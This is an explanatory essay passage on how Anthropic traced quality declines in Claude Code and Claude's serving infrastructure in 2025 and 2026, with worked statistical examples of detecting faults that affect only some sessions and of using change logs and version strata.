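Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Neither staff use nor internal evaluations initially reproduced the problems.

The bug that removed earlier reasoning was especially hard to find because it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it difficult to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The length instruction had also passed weeks of internal tests. Engineers detected its harmful effect only when they used a broader set of evaluations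 and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did.

A fault in a small share of sessions barely changes the overall failure rate. Suppose 5% of sessions resume after a long break, and a bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 30%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 11%, and detecting that with 80% power would take about 14,700 sessions in each period. If the analyst looks at resumed sessions separately, about 60 in each period are enough, which is roughly how many a random sample of 1,200 sessions would contain.

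Some of the public evidence was also misleading. BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. VentureBeat reported that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs shared, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. The larger fall therefore came mostly from the added tasks.

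Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another explanation, that users had got used to the tool and noticed its flaws more. This could increase complaints and swearing in prompts, but it would not directly make the model edit more files without reading them.

Companies also have some reason to doubt such complaints. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that they often turn out to be unfounded, though he was reporting a case where the problem was real. A faulty update in August 2025 had made some replies worse for 56.5 hours. In an April 2026 note on Anthropic's findings, he concluded that the Claude Code complaints also had real causes.

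### The serving faults of 2025

The August update was part of an earlier episode with the same pattern. In September 2025, Anthropic reported three serving faults. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August.

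About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had a much worse experience than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server. The share of requests sent to the wrong servers also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

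Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, because it had no clear way to link reports to recent changes.

With logs that identify the server, an analyst could have compared the two kinds of server with little risk from mix shift. If the routing error sends short requests to the wrong servers regardless of their content, those requests have the same task mix on both kinds of server at any given hour. Any difference in quality must then come from the servers or from chance. It would be better to compare whole conversations than single messages, since messages in the same conversation tend to stay on one server.

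After this episode, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The 2026 faults arose in a different part of the deployed system. They affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so probes sent through the API would have missed them.

### Change logs and strata by version

A dated change log helps an analyst test whether a system change came early enough to explain a change in behaviour. Anthropic's public log for Claude Code is unusually detailed. But its entries for 16 April include Opus 4.7 and omit the length instruction, and its entries for the week of 9 February omit adaptive thinking. A provider's internal log should also cover system prompts, server settings and experiments, and record who received each change and when.

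An analyst can't tell from release dates alone which system answered a request. According to the public log, medium effort became the default for Max and Team subscribers on 4 March. The log's entry for the return to high effort on 7 April lists Team, Enterprise and several other groups, but not individual Max subscribers. Anthropic later described a general reversal. The log also records the removal of the "max" effort level from Claude Code on 10 March. An analyst therefore needs each request's settings, not just the default on that date.

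With those records, the analyst can divide sessions by version and setting as well as by task. For the bug that removed reasoning, the important division is between sessions that resumed after an hour and those that did not. For subagents, it is important to divide calls by the model that handled them, because InfoQ reports that users found Claude Code passing work to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected.

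Users also install updates at different times, so two versions often run on the same day. Comparing them over the same period avoids the effect of seasonal changes in work. But people who update early may bring different tasks, so the analyst should still compare the versions within each kind of task.

Users who had already chosen high effort are a useful comparison group for the change in default effort, because the new default did not affect them. Suppose edits to unread files rise by 6 percentage points among users who moved from high to medium effort, and by 2 points among those who stayed on high. The extra 4 points are an estimate of the effect of lower effort, assuming the two groups' work would otherwise have affected the measure equally. The analyst can check this assumption by comparing the two groups' trends before 4 March to see if they were parallel.
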